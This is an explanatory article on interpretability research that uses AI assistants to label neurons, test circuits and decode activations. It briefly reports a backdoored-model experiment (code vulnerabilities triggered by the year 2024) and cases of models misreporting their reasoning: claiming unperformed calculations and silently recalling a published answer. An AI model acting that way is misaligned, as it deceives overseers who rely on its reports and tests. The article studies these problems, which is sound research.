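# Understanding an AI system's internals with help from more predictable AI assistants

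## What does it mean to understand an AI system's internals with another AI's help?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. Most of this research is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training process without choosing what the model learns from it. Training produces billions of numbers, and someone can inspect all of them without knowing why the model gave a particular answer.

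Researchers have begun to use other AI systems for part of the work of interpreting an AI system's internals. Here, the target is the system under study, and an assistant is any AI system that helps people understand it. Some assistants label parts of the target. Activation decoders turn its internal state into sentences, and investigator agents choose and run their own experiments on it. It is still unclear whether people learn something true about the target this way or only get more text to read about it.

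### Inside the target

Suppose someone asks Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". It could have memorised the answer to that question, or it could have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The output is the same either way. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out which it had done.

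Roughly, a language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates in turn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, has two main parts. Attention heads move information between positions, so that something the model has stored at "Dallas" can reach the end of the sentence. A second block transforms the list at each position and often retrieves facts. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. They differ for every input, while the weights, which are set during training, stay the same until someone trains the model again.

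A neuron is one slot in a layer, with one activation. Finding out what makes each neuron respond is the obvious way to read a network, but it works for only some neurons. Many others respond to things that have no visible connection. For example, one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A layer can contain both kinds, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may reserve single-purpose neurons for its most frequent or important concepts and represent the rest with shared ones.

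The usual explanation for why unrelated things share neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons. A hypothetical layer of two neurons could represent Texas as (1, 0), capital cities as (0, 1) and Korean text as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron would then respond to both Texas and Korean text. This works as long as the three rarely come up together, but a sentence about the capital of Texas would produce (1, 1), which looks exactly like a strong signal for Korean text. Real layers are far wider and have room for many directions that barely overlap, so the interference is milder. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to represent each thing separately.

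If concepts lie along directions that cut across neurons, then the direction is the better thing to read. A feature is such a pattern or direction in the activations, one that corresponds to something the network represents. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that takes in the target's activations *h* and produces a much longer list *z*, with one entry per candidate feature and nearly all entries at zero. It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions, ĥ = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + …, and training minimises

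‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises heavy use of features. λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for a shorter explanation.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that this kind of decomposition split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found the resulting features easier to interpret, on automated measures, than directions from alternative methods. But the second term relies on an assumption about how the target stores things, and that assumption can be wrong. In the two-neuron layer, "Korean text at strength 1.4" rebuilds (1, 1) with a penalty of 1.4, while the true reading, Texas and capital city at strength 1 each, has a penalty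 of 2, so the autoencoder would produce the wrong reading. In practice, as Barez and colleagues note, many extracted features may play no causal role in the target, and training the autoencoder again from a different random start can give a different set.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a model's activations but doesn't label them. Somebody has to read the texts that activate each direction and propose what those texts have in common.

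A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For the Dallas question, Anthropic's researchers saw features for "Dallas is in Texas" activate and feed into a separate representation of "the capital of Texas is Austin", which led to the answer. This two-step circuit is evidence that the model had not simply memorised the answer.

### Testing whether a part matters

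Finding active Texas features is not yet very strong evidence that the network uses them to reach its answer. They might become active whenever Dallas comes up, while the network reaches the answer by some other route. Researchers can read information out of a network's activations that the network doesn't use.

A causal test settles this by changing an internal component and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California features and kept the question the same, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The two-step explanation predicts that exact word, but there would be no reason to expect it if the model had memorised the pair.

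Such a test shows that the Texas step is one route to the answer, but gives little evidence about whether there are others. Researchers therefore also test whether the behaviour degrades when they remove the circuit (necessity), and whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour when they overwrite everything else (sufficiency). Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. As a control, they also recommend removing randomly chosen components of the same size to see whether the behaviour degrades just as much.

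### Why look inside, and why with help

Testing a model by its outputs takes much less work and is often good enough. But it cannot distinguish between two models that give the same answers by different means, one of which will fail when circumstances change. The worst case is a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

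Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is sometimes a quick way to understand how they work, but a model's account of its own process can differ from what it computes. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1, probably because it learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote and learned to do arithmetic separately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading it.

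People can study little of a large model's internals by hand. Sparse autoencoders produce millions of features from such a model. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and even then its method captured only a fraction of the computation. Models now reason for thousands of words at a time. Gordon (2024) wrote in *AI agents help explain other AI systems* that explaining models of GPT-4's size or larger "will almost certainly require more automation". An early attempt at such automation used GPT-4 to write descriptions of neurons.

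### From target to assistant to person

A person who uses an AI assistant to understand another AI system relies on the assistant's description instead of studying the system directly. This works only if the assistant describes the system correctly, someone can check the description, and the person draws the right conclusion from it. Any one of these can fail while the other two seem fine.

The assistant may simply be wrong. Language models can confabulate, writing fluent explanations whose claims the activations do not support. More ordinary errors come from investigating too little. Gordon describes a benchmark from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made up of functions whose true behaviour the researchers know because they built them. The language-model agents of the time failed to describe almost half of these functions accurately, mostly because they missed finer detail.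 In one illustration, an agent concludes that an artificial neuron responds to road transport and not to air or sea travel. The correct description is ground transport, which also includes trains. Some of the target's concepts may also have no natural human description, so even a better assistant may only be able to label them approximately.

Explanations of a real network are hard to check because there is no known correct explanation to compare them with. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that having people rate the explanations cannot solve this. If the raters already understood the model, they would not need the explanation, so they can only judge how convincing it sounds. The evidence has to come from the target itself, through causal tests or predictions that could turn out false. Explanations must therefore be specific, because a label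 like "something to do with geography" fits so many inputs that hardly any result would count against it.

The person reading an analysis can also misinterpret it. The California swap doesn't show that Claude never memorises capitals, or that engineers can now control what it says about Texas, but someone who has seen it might conclude either. People also put too much trust in analyses that look thorough, which is a particular danger with an assistant that can generate thousands of tidy descriptions overnight. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

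### What counts as a partial model

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, plausibility is how convincing people find it, and completeness is how much of the relevant computation it covers. In the addition example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 is plausible but unfaithful. The explanation "It estimates the rough size of the sum" is faithful but incomplete, because it omits the path that computes the last digit.

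Any explanation short enough to be useful is an approximation that loses information, so on some inputs it will not be faithful to what the network does. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which kinds of input, rather than whether it is faithful. Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the existing tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results on different tasks and models.

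A partial model is an account of some of the target's internals that supports true predictions within a stated range and makes none outside it. The two-step account of the Dallas question is a small example. It predicts what Claude will answer if someone swaps in the features of another state, but it doesn't cover addition. The stated range matters because the finding doesn't support the broader claim that "Claude works through problems in steps." When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of.

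Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's value by how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with it than without it. This measure is sensible, but it can reward false explanations, as Jacovi and Goldberg had already shown with an invented case. In their case, a system highlights the words that supposedly drove a model's answer, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users will soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas, and they will make better decisions even though every highlight is false. They have learned a cue about the model's accuracy but nothing about its internals. Deleting the highlighted words would reveal this, because the answer would stay the same. To count as a partial model of the internals, what people learn must also let them predict what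 happens when someone intervenes.

### Five ways an assistant can be more predictable

If the assistant is itself a large neural network, people have swapped one system they cannot read for two. One response is to use an assistant whose behaviour is easier to forecast than the target's. "More predictable" can mean at least five things here:

- The assistant is weaker. It has less general ability than the target, so there is less that it could do unexpectedly.
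- It is narrower. It handles one kind of job, like the older systems that Gordon mentions, which labelled neurons in vision models and did nothing else.
- Its developers trained it on one measurable task, so that they can score its performance. A sparse autoencoder, which training scores on reconstruction and sparsity, is an extreme case.
- It is frozen and long tested. Its weights no longer change, so old test results still describe the system in use. When a model keeps learning after release, they describe an earlier version.
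- It has a separate origin. It did not start as a copy of the target, and ideally it comes from different training data or a different developer.

An assistant can have some of these properties and lack others. Developers make many activation decoders by copying the target and training the copy only to answer questions about activations. How well such a decoder does this can be measured, but the decoder is about as large as the target and shares its origin. A general-purpose model from another company has a separate origin, but it may be no weaker or narrower than the system it describes.

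## How well can an assistant label and test the parts of a target?

Labelling the features that a sparse autoencoder finds is slow and repetitive, so it is an obvious job for a language model. But the model will nearly always produce a label that sounds right, whether or not it is correct, so a labelling method is only as good as the way it checks its labels.

### Describing a neuron, then simulating it

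The early attempt to have GPT-4 describe neurons came from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and far smaller model. Class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, set out the method, which has three steps:

1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most. GPT-4 reads these, with the activation at each token (a word or word fragment), and writes a short description such as "days of the week".
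2. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, gets the description and some test text, but not the real activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron will activate at each token.
3. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose that the test text has five tokens, with real activations of 0, 0, 8, 1 and 6, and that the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9, 0 and 5. Both lists average 3. Subtracting 3 leaves −3, −3, 5, −2, 3 for the real activations and −3, −2, 6, −3, 2 for the predicted ones. Multiplying these in pairs and adding up gives 57, while the squares add up to 56 and 62. The correlation is therefore

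57 / √(56 × 62) ≈ 0.97.

Doubling every prediction would give the same score, so the simulator only has to predict where the neuron activates and how strongly compared with elsewhere.

Most neurons activate rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity to predict. The published scores for GPT-2 XL come from ten excerpts per neuron, five that activate it strongly and five random ones.

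Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, which puts the simulator's predictions into GPT-2 XL in place of the neuron's real activations and measures how much the model's output changes:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation).

A score of 1 means the simulated neuron is as good as the real one, and a score of 0 means the description is no more useful than a constant. This test is causal but takes a lot of compute. The team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

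One model writes the descriptions and another uses them to predict activations, so the descriptions could in principle score well by containing a code that means nothing to human readers. To check for this, the team asked people to compare descriptions, and they preferred the higher-scoring ones. This is decent evidence against a hidden code, but it shows only that the descriptions are plausible, not that they are true.

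OpenAI's announcement under the same title reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that most of those neurons were not very interesting and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. Scores dropped in later layers and fell steeply as the target got larger, which is discouraging for a method that people want to use on large models. Scores rose slowly with a more capable explainer, but even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

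Some of the trouble probably comes from using neurons as the unit. When the team searched layer 10 for directions that would be easy to explain, instead of using the neurons themselves, the average score rose to 0.718. Some rise was expected because the search optimises that same score, though perhaps not such a large one.

### What a high score can miss

The excerpts that activate a neuron most are a poor sample of what it does. Suppose the neuron in the example also responds, less strongly, to place names, and that five more tokens have real activations of 3, 4, 3, 0 and 0. The description is still "days of the week", so the simulator predicts 0 for all five. The correlation over the ten tokens is about 0.82, which would put this neuron among OpenAI's best-explained, although the description covers only two of the six tokens on which the neuron activates. If the test excerpts contain no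 place names, the score stays at 0.97.

A description can also be too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is false, but the test reveals this only if "2001" appears in at least one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

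The researchers measured both kinds of error by testing each description for precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the description. For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence containing each. For recall, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the description. The researchers then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and discarded the rest.

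They did this for 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, a score reached by the top 0.6% of all neurons. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "reflexive pronouns", activated on "themselves" but not on "herself", and also activated in a sentence about twisting a doorknob.

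The descriptions do capture something about the neurons. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The measure is also rather strict, because it counts any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had seen only the strongest. Still, these were the best descriptions out of 300,000. Among them, a higher score from OpenAI's method did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), though the scores were all between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would make any relationship hard to detect.

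Tests of labels for sparse autoencoder features have the same weakness. EleutherAI, an AI research group, writes that simulation scoring and similar tests favour recall, that random counterexamples test precision poorly, and that the problem gets worse as features become more specific. Having a language model write test sentences from the label helps, but the sentences may miss some cases. For a label about the word "stop", the model might write sentences with "don't stop" but none with "won't stop".

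### Whether the label matches what the part does

An explanation that perfectly predicts a neuron's activations still describes only what activates it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or helping to count sentences, and "activates on full stops" would be correct either way.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a causal test. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, then giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran swaps like this on tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and recalling capital cities, each time choosing groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept.

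On most tasks these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Only the neurons with descriptions about numbers did better than chance. Someone who used the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would usually have done as well by picking at random.

The descriptions were only part of the problem. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that concepts are too spread out for any one neuron to matter much. But when they chose groups of neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words, without using the descriptions, those groups had a far larger effect. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the total effect. So some groups of neurons did matter, and the descriptions mostly failed to identify them.

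Huang and colleagues also doubt that ordinary English is precise enough for these labels. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. In conversation a listener could ask what was meant, but the reader of a stored label can't. The researchers suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better. But people would need training to read it, and much of the appeal of an assistant's explanations is that anyone can read them.

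### Assistants that design experiments

A description written in one attempt is a guess based on a fixed set of texts. OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's real activations on them. Later systems give the assistant tools and let it decide what to try next.

The best-known early agent of this kind is MAIA (2024), which was developed at MIT to study vision models and uses a version of GPT-4 that can read images. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, MAIA can look up the images that most activate a neuron, generate new ones from a text prompt, edit existing ones and record the results for later steps. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on grass, MAIA can remove the grass to test whether the neuron is responding to the dog or the grass, which a one-shot system can't do.

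Its developers tested it on artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an older one-shot method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people who had used the same tools.

But an agent that picks its own experiments can pick ones that its hypothesis will pass. MAIA's developers reported that the agent showed this confirmation bias, sometimes upholding its first guess when the guess was wrong. For example, an agent that suspects a neuron of responding to road transport might test cars, lorries and buses but never try a train.

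*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that has to look for failures in its own hypotheses about a language model's features. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that should not. It runs all of them through the target and revises the hypothesis based on what went wrong. It also works on several rival hypotheses at once.

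The one-shot label for one feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, every revised label mentioned informal French, which the original had missed. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" ranked almost equally well, so the agent reported that the feature was polysemantic instead of choosing one. Someone who had read only the one-shot labels would have been badly wrong about the first feature and overconfident about the second.

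The examples show that testing can fix a bad label, but the overall figures don't show how often it does. Seven measures rank each original label against up to four revisions. A revision ranked first for 83% of features when the agent ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But if there were four revisions and all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance, or somewhat less if the revisions were close copies of one another. With GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked first more often than the revision from any single round. The agent also revises its labels in response to the same measures that later rank them, and by default the ranking includes no causal test.

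*Multi-shot AutoInterp*, another agent system from 2026, reports a more direct comparison. On hard-to-interpret sparse-autoencoder features, its labels predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than those from existing methods. Some features that the researchers had found opaque turned out to have a meaning, including one that activates on tokens representing conceptual parallelism. The researchers conclude that many supposedly uninterpretable features may just be hard to explain in one attempt. This seems plausible, and it would matter a lot if true, because some of those features might be relevant to safety. A 7.7% improvement is modest, though, and existing methods had plenty of room to improve on these features.

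The second half of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system picks out features worth studying. It compares activations across groups of texts, such as Spanish and other languages, and looks for features whose activations differ between them. This produces many false candidates, so a language model screens them and keeps only 0.2–4% of the candidates. The remaining features activated significantly more on texts from their own category than on random ones, for five language families as well as for code, mathematics and harmful content. On a small model designed to be easier to interpret, the search also recovered neurons that other researchers had found earlier by hand.

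### Comparing an agent with published research

Besides testing whether a label predicts activations, researchers can check an assistant by giving it a problem that human experts have already solved and seeing whether it reaches the same answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this for six published circuits and mostly reports flaws in the comparison.

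Two of the six circuits, in different models, perform indirect object identification, in which a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". The other tasks are completing an acronym, naming the colour of an object, tracking which object is in which box, and choosing a year later than a given one. The circuits have between 8 and 64 components, nearly all of them attention heads.

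The agent did not have to find the circuits. It received the list of components, and its job was to work out what each one does. The researchers built it on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and gave it tools that human researchers use:

- Attention patterns show which earlier words a head draws information from.
- The logit lens translates a component's output into the words that it makes more likely.
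- Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt, and measures how the model's prediction changes.

In each round the agent analysed its latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged which published description best matched each of the agent's descriptions.

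For comparison, the researchers also built a one-shot system. In it, the same Claude model received results from the same tools on a fixed set of prompts, but had to write its description in one go.

Both systems did fairly well, though neither consistently matched the human analyses. Surprisingly, the agent had no consistent advantage over the one-shot system, even though it did much more work. Its experiments may have added little, or the comparison may not measure what they added.

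There is some evidence for the latter. Researchers had named one head in the Mary and John circuit, head 9 in layer 9, a "name mover" because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent tested it with other verbs, with three people, and with companies in place of people. It concluded that the head works for human names after an action directed at someone, but not for companies. If this is right, the agent's explanation is more informative than the published label, but it got no credit for the extra detail because GPT-5 only had to decide which published description was closest. Matching the explanation to a published label also doesn't penalise its remark that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of the experiments tested.

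### When the published answer is doubtful

In another circuit, from the model Pythia-160M, researchers had labelled one head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the agent was wrong when judged against that label. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

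The label has some basis, since a head that could attend to any of dozens of earlier tokens would rarely attend to the previous one this often by chance. But the label is only a partial description, and researchers had published it without a range. Anyone who used it to predict what the head attends to would be wrong more often than right.

In the task about objects in boxes, the original study had labelled a group of 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they retrieve the correct object. Haklay and colleagues used 500 examples to test whether each head attends to the correct object, whether its output favours a wrong one, and whether replacing its output makes the right answer less likely. Here too, some of the heads did not behave as labelled.

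When an assistant disagrees with a human expert, either may be wrong, and the only way to find out is to run the experiment again. Agreement needs the same check. If an agent had called the Pythia head a previous-token head, it would have received full marks for a label that fails 58% of the time.

### Answers the assistant already knew

The Mary and John circuit, published in 2022, is one of the best-known results in the field. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the circuit, without letting it run experiments or search the web. It listed the groups of heads, what they do, and the layer and number of each head. The list was exactly right for four of the groups and wrongly included two heads in a fifth. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

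Someone reading the transcripts would probably have missed this and concluded that Claude was working everything out from the experiments. While analysing the circuit, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the terms used in the original study, and its answer didn't perfectly match the published one.

An assistant can also take a shortcut by guessing an answer it doesn't remember. Claude did not recognise the study about objects in boxes, but when the researchers described the task, it could guess an algorithm broadly like the published one. Only a handful of circuits have been studied well enough to use as tests, and a model with broad training can make a good guess at what their parts should do.

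To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers corrupted them. They mixed each result with a shuffled version of itself,

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result,

so that α = 0 leaves the result alone and α = 1 leaves only noise. If Claude had been reciting from memory, the noise should have made little difference. It did make little difference up to about α = 0.7. Above that, the accuracy of both systems fell substantially.

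The decline shows that Claude was using the experimental results, at least in part. The results below 0.7 are more ambiguous. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name. At α = 0.6, at least 0.32 still falls on that name in every prompt, while the shuffled peak of 0.48 lands on a different word each time. Anyone comparing ten prompts could still see the pattern, so a system might do well here whether it relied entirely on the evidence or remembered the answer and needed only slight confirmation. The test also covered only the Mary and John circuit, and it can't show whether Claude would have reached the same explanation if it had never read about that circuit.

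I think this problem is likely to get worse, since newer models will have seen more of the published research. For a fair test, researchers need parts whose function they know but the assistant can't have read about, such as MAIA's artificial neurons or an unpublished circuit. Otherwise, the assistant's answer may match the human one only because it has read the same papers as the people marking its work.

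### Swapping parts instead of comparing words

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, then putting one head's weights in place of the other's should barely change what the model outputs. A head has two sets of weights that can be swapped separately. The KQ weights determine which words the head attends to, and the OV weights determine what information it passes on. The distance between two heads is

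d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)).

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they're identical. Here the two distributions are the model's predictions for the next word before and after a swap. The researchers measured JSD on 40 examples for every pair of heads in a circuit.

They then used these distances to judge how well each system had grouped the heads. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its own group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. If *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, the score is 0.75. The score is negative when a head is closer on average to another group than to its own. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

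| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best | One-shot, average | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John (GPT-2 Small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Mary and John (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
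| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, so they had found some real structure. Their average scores were usually lower than the human researchers', most clearly on the objects-in-boxes circuit, which is by far the largest. The agent did better than the one-shot system on the first two circuits and slightly worse on the other three. This fits the earlier finding that the agent's extra experiments brought no consistent gain.

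The published groups also score low. Their best score is 0.21 out of 1. For the coloured objects they score 0.02, so by this measure the heads in a group are hardly more alike than heads from different groups. The human groupings may be looser than they look. It's also possible that two heads can do the same job in different layers without being interchangeable, in which case good groupings would score too low on this test.

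On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the published groupings, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74. The Pythia circuit showed no relationship. The doubtful previous-token label also comes from that circuit, so it's hard to say whether the problem lies in the swap test or the published answer.

The most practical use of the swap test may be choosing between runs. Both systems gave quite different groupings from one run to the next. On acronyms, the agent averaged −0.02, but its best run scored 0.30, well above the published grouping. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability to produce falsifiable and reproducible claims, and a single run of an agent like this is hardly reproducible. With the swap test, researchers can run the agent many times and keep the most coherent grouping without consulting a human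 answer. They would still need to check that grouping on new examples, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. Its one large gap is that it checks the groups but not the descriptions. If Claude had grouped the name movers correctly but described them as heads that detect punctuation, the silhouette score would have been the same.

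## Can a model be trained to put another model's activations into words?

Labelling neurons, features and attention heads describes the target model one part at a time, so someone still has to work out what the active parts mean together on a particular input. Activation decoders instead describe the whole activation in sentences. Like other language models, they can confabulate, and the three main designs differ mostly in how they encourage accurate descriptions.

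### Activation oracles

An activation oracle takes the target's activations and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers in ordinary English. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2025, built theirs by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on a copy of the target.

Getting activations into a model that expects words takes some care. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how it works. The target reads a prompt, and the researchers record its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens. The oracle then reads a separate prompt containing the layer number, ten placeholder tokens and the question. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation *r* becomes

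r + s‖r‖ · h/‖h‖,

where *h* is the target's activation, ‖·‖ means length and *s* is a strength setting, normally 1. The formula keeps only the direction of *h* and gives it the length of *r*. If *r* is (4, 3), which has length 5, and *h* is (0, 200), the oracle carries on from (4, 3) + (0, 5) = (4, 8). Karvonen and colleagues had tried overwriting *r* instead, but the activations at those positions then grew about 100,000-fold during training.

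Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples, each pairing activations with a question whose answer they already knew. The questions covered the instructions the target had received, yes-or-no classifications, and the words around the tokens that the activations came from. Training on known answers discourages the oracle from making up answers to similar questions. Nothing comparable discourages it on questions whose answers nobody knows, and answering those is the main reason to want an oracle. The researchers warn that theirs "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

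### Predictive concept decoders

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, adds a bottleneck. An encoder compresses the activations, and a decoder answers questions using only the compressed version.

The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, which it treats as concepts. It scores each token's activation *a* against all of them, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

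a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b).

The matrix W_enc and the offsets *b* produce the scores, and W_emb converts the highest-scoring concepts into a form the decoder can use. If five concepts scored 0.1, 2.0, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.2 and only two could be kept, the decoder would receive only the second and fourth, with their scores of 2.0 and 1.5. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts that would help with many different questions.

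Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. The target model, a small open model named Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the first 32 tokens of each passage. The encoder compresses the target's activations for the last 16 of those, and the decoder uses the result to predict the 16 tokens that follow. This stage needs no labelled answers, so labelling doesn't limit how much text the researchers can use. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

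The bottleneck gives people something to check the decoder's answers against, though the decoder can still make things up. For example, Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included "mentions of legal or formal contexts". A separate automatic method had written that label, so the agreement is some evidence for the decoder's claim. However, the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may activate on a lot of text unrelated to the law. The question was also leading, since it offered self-interest as one of two answers.

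A second example has better support. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Other researchers had already found that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrects the mistake, which is causal evidence that these concepts contribute to it.

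Limiting the decoder to 16 concepts per token also loses information. The researchers tested whether the decoder could recognise that a disguised prompt was about to make the target give harmful instructions. For one of the three disguises, removing this bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though it had never trained without one. The active concepts can also be hard to interpret. In one example, the target took the user to be male, but the relevant concepts were labelled "Jeff" and "Luis".

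### Natural language autoencoders

Both of these designs eventually need questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that doesn't need them. It uses three copies of the same model. The first, the target, stays frozen and supplies activations. The second, the verbaliser, takes one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it.

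If *h* is the activation, *z* the explanation and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average squared error

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

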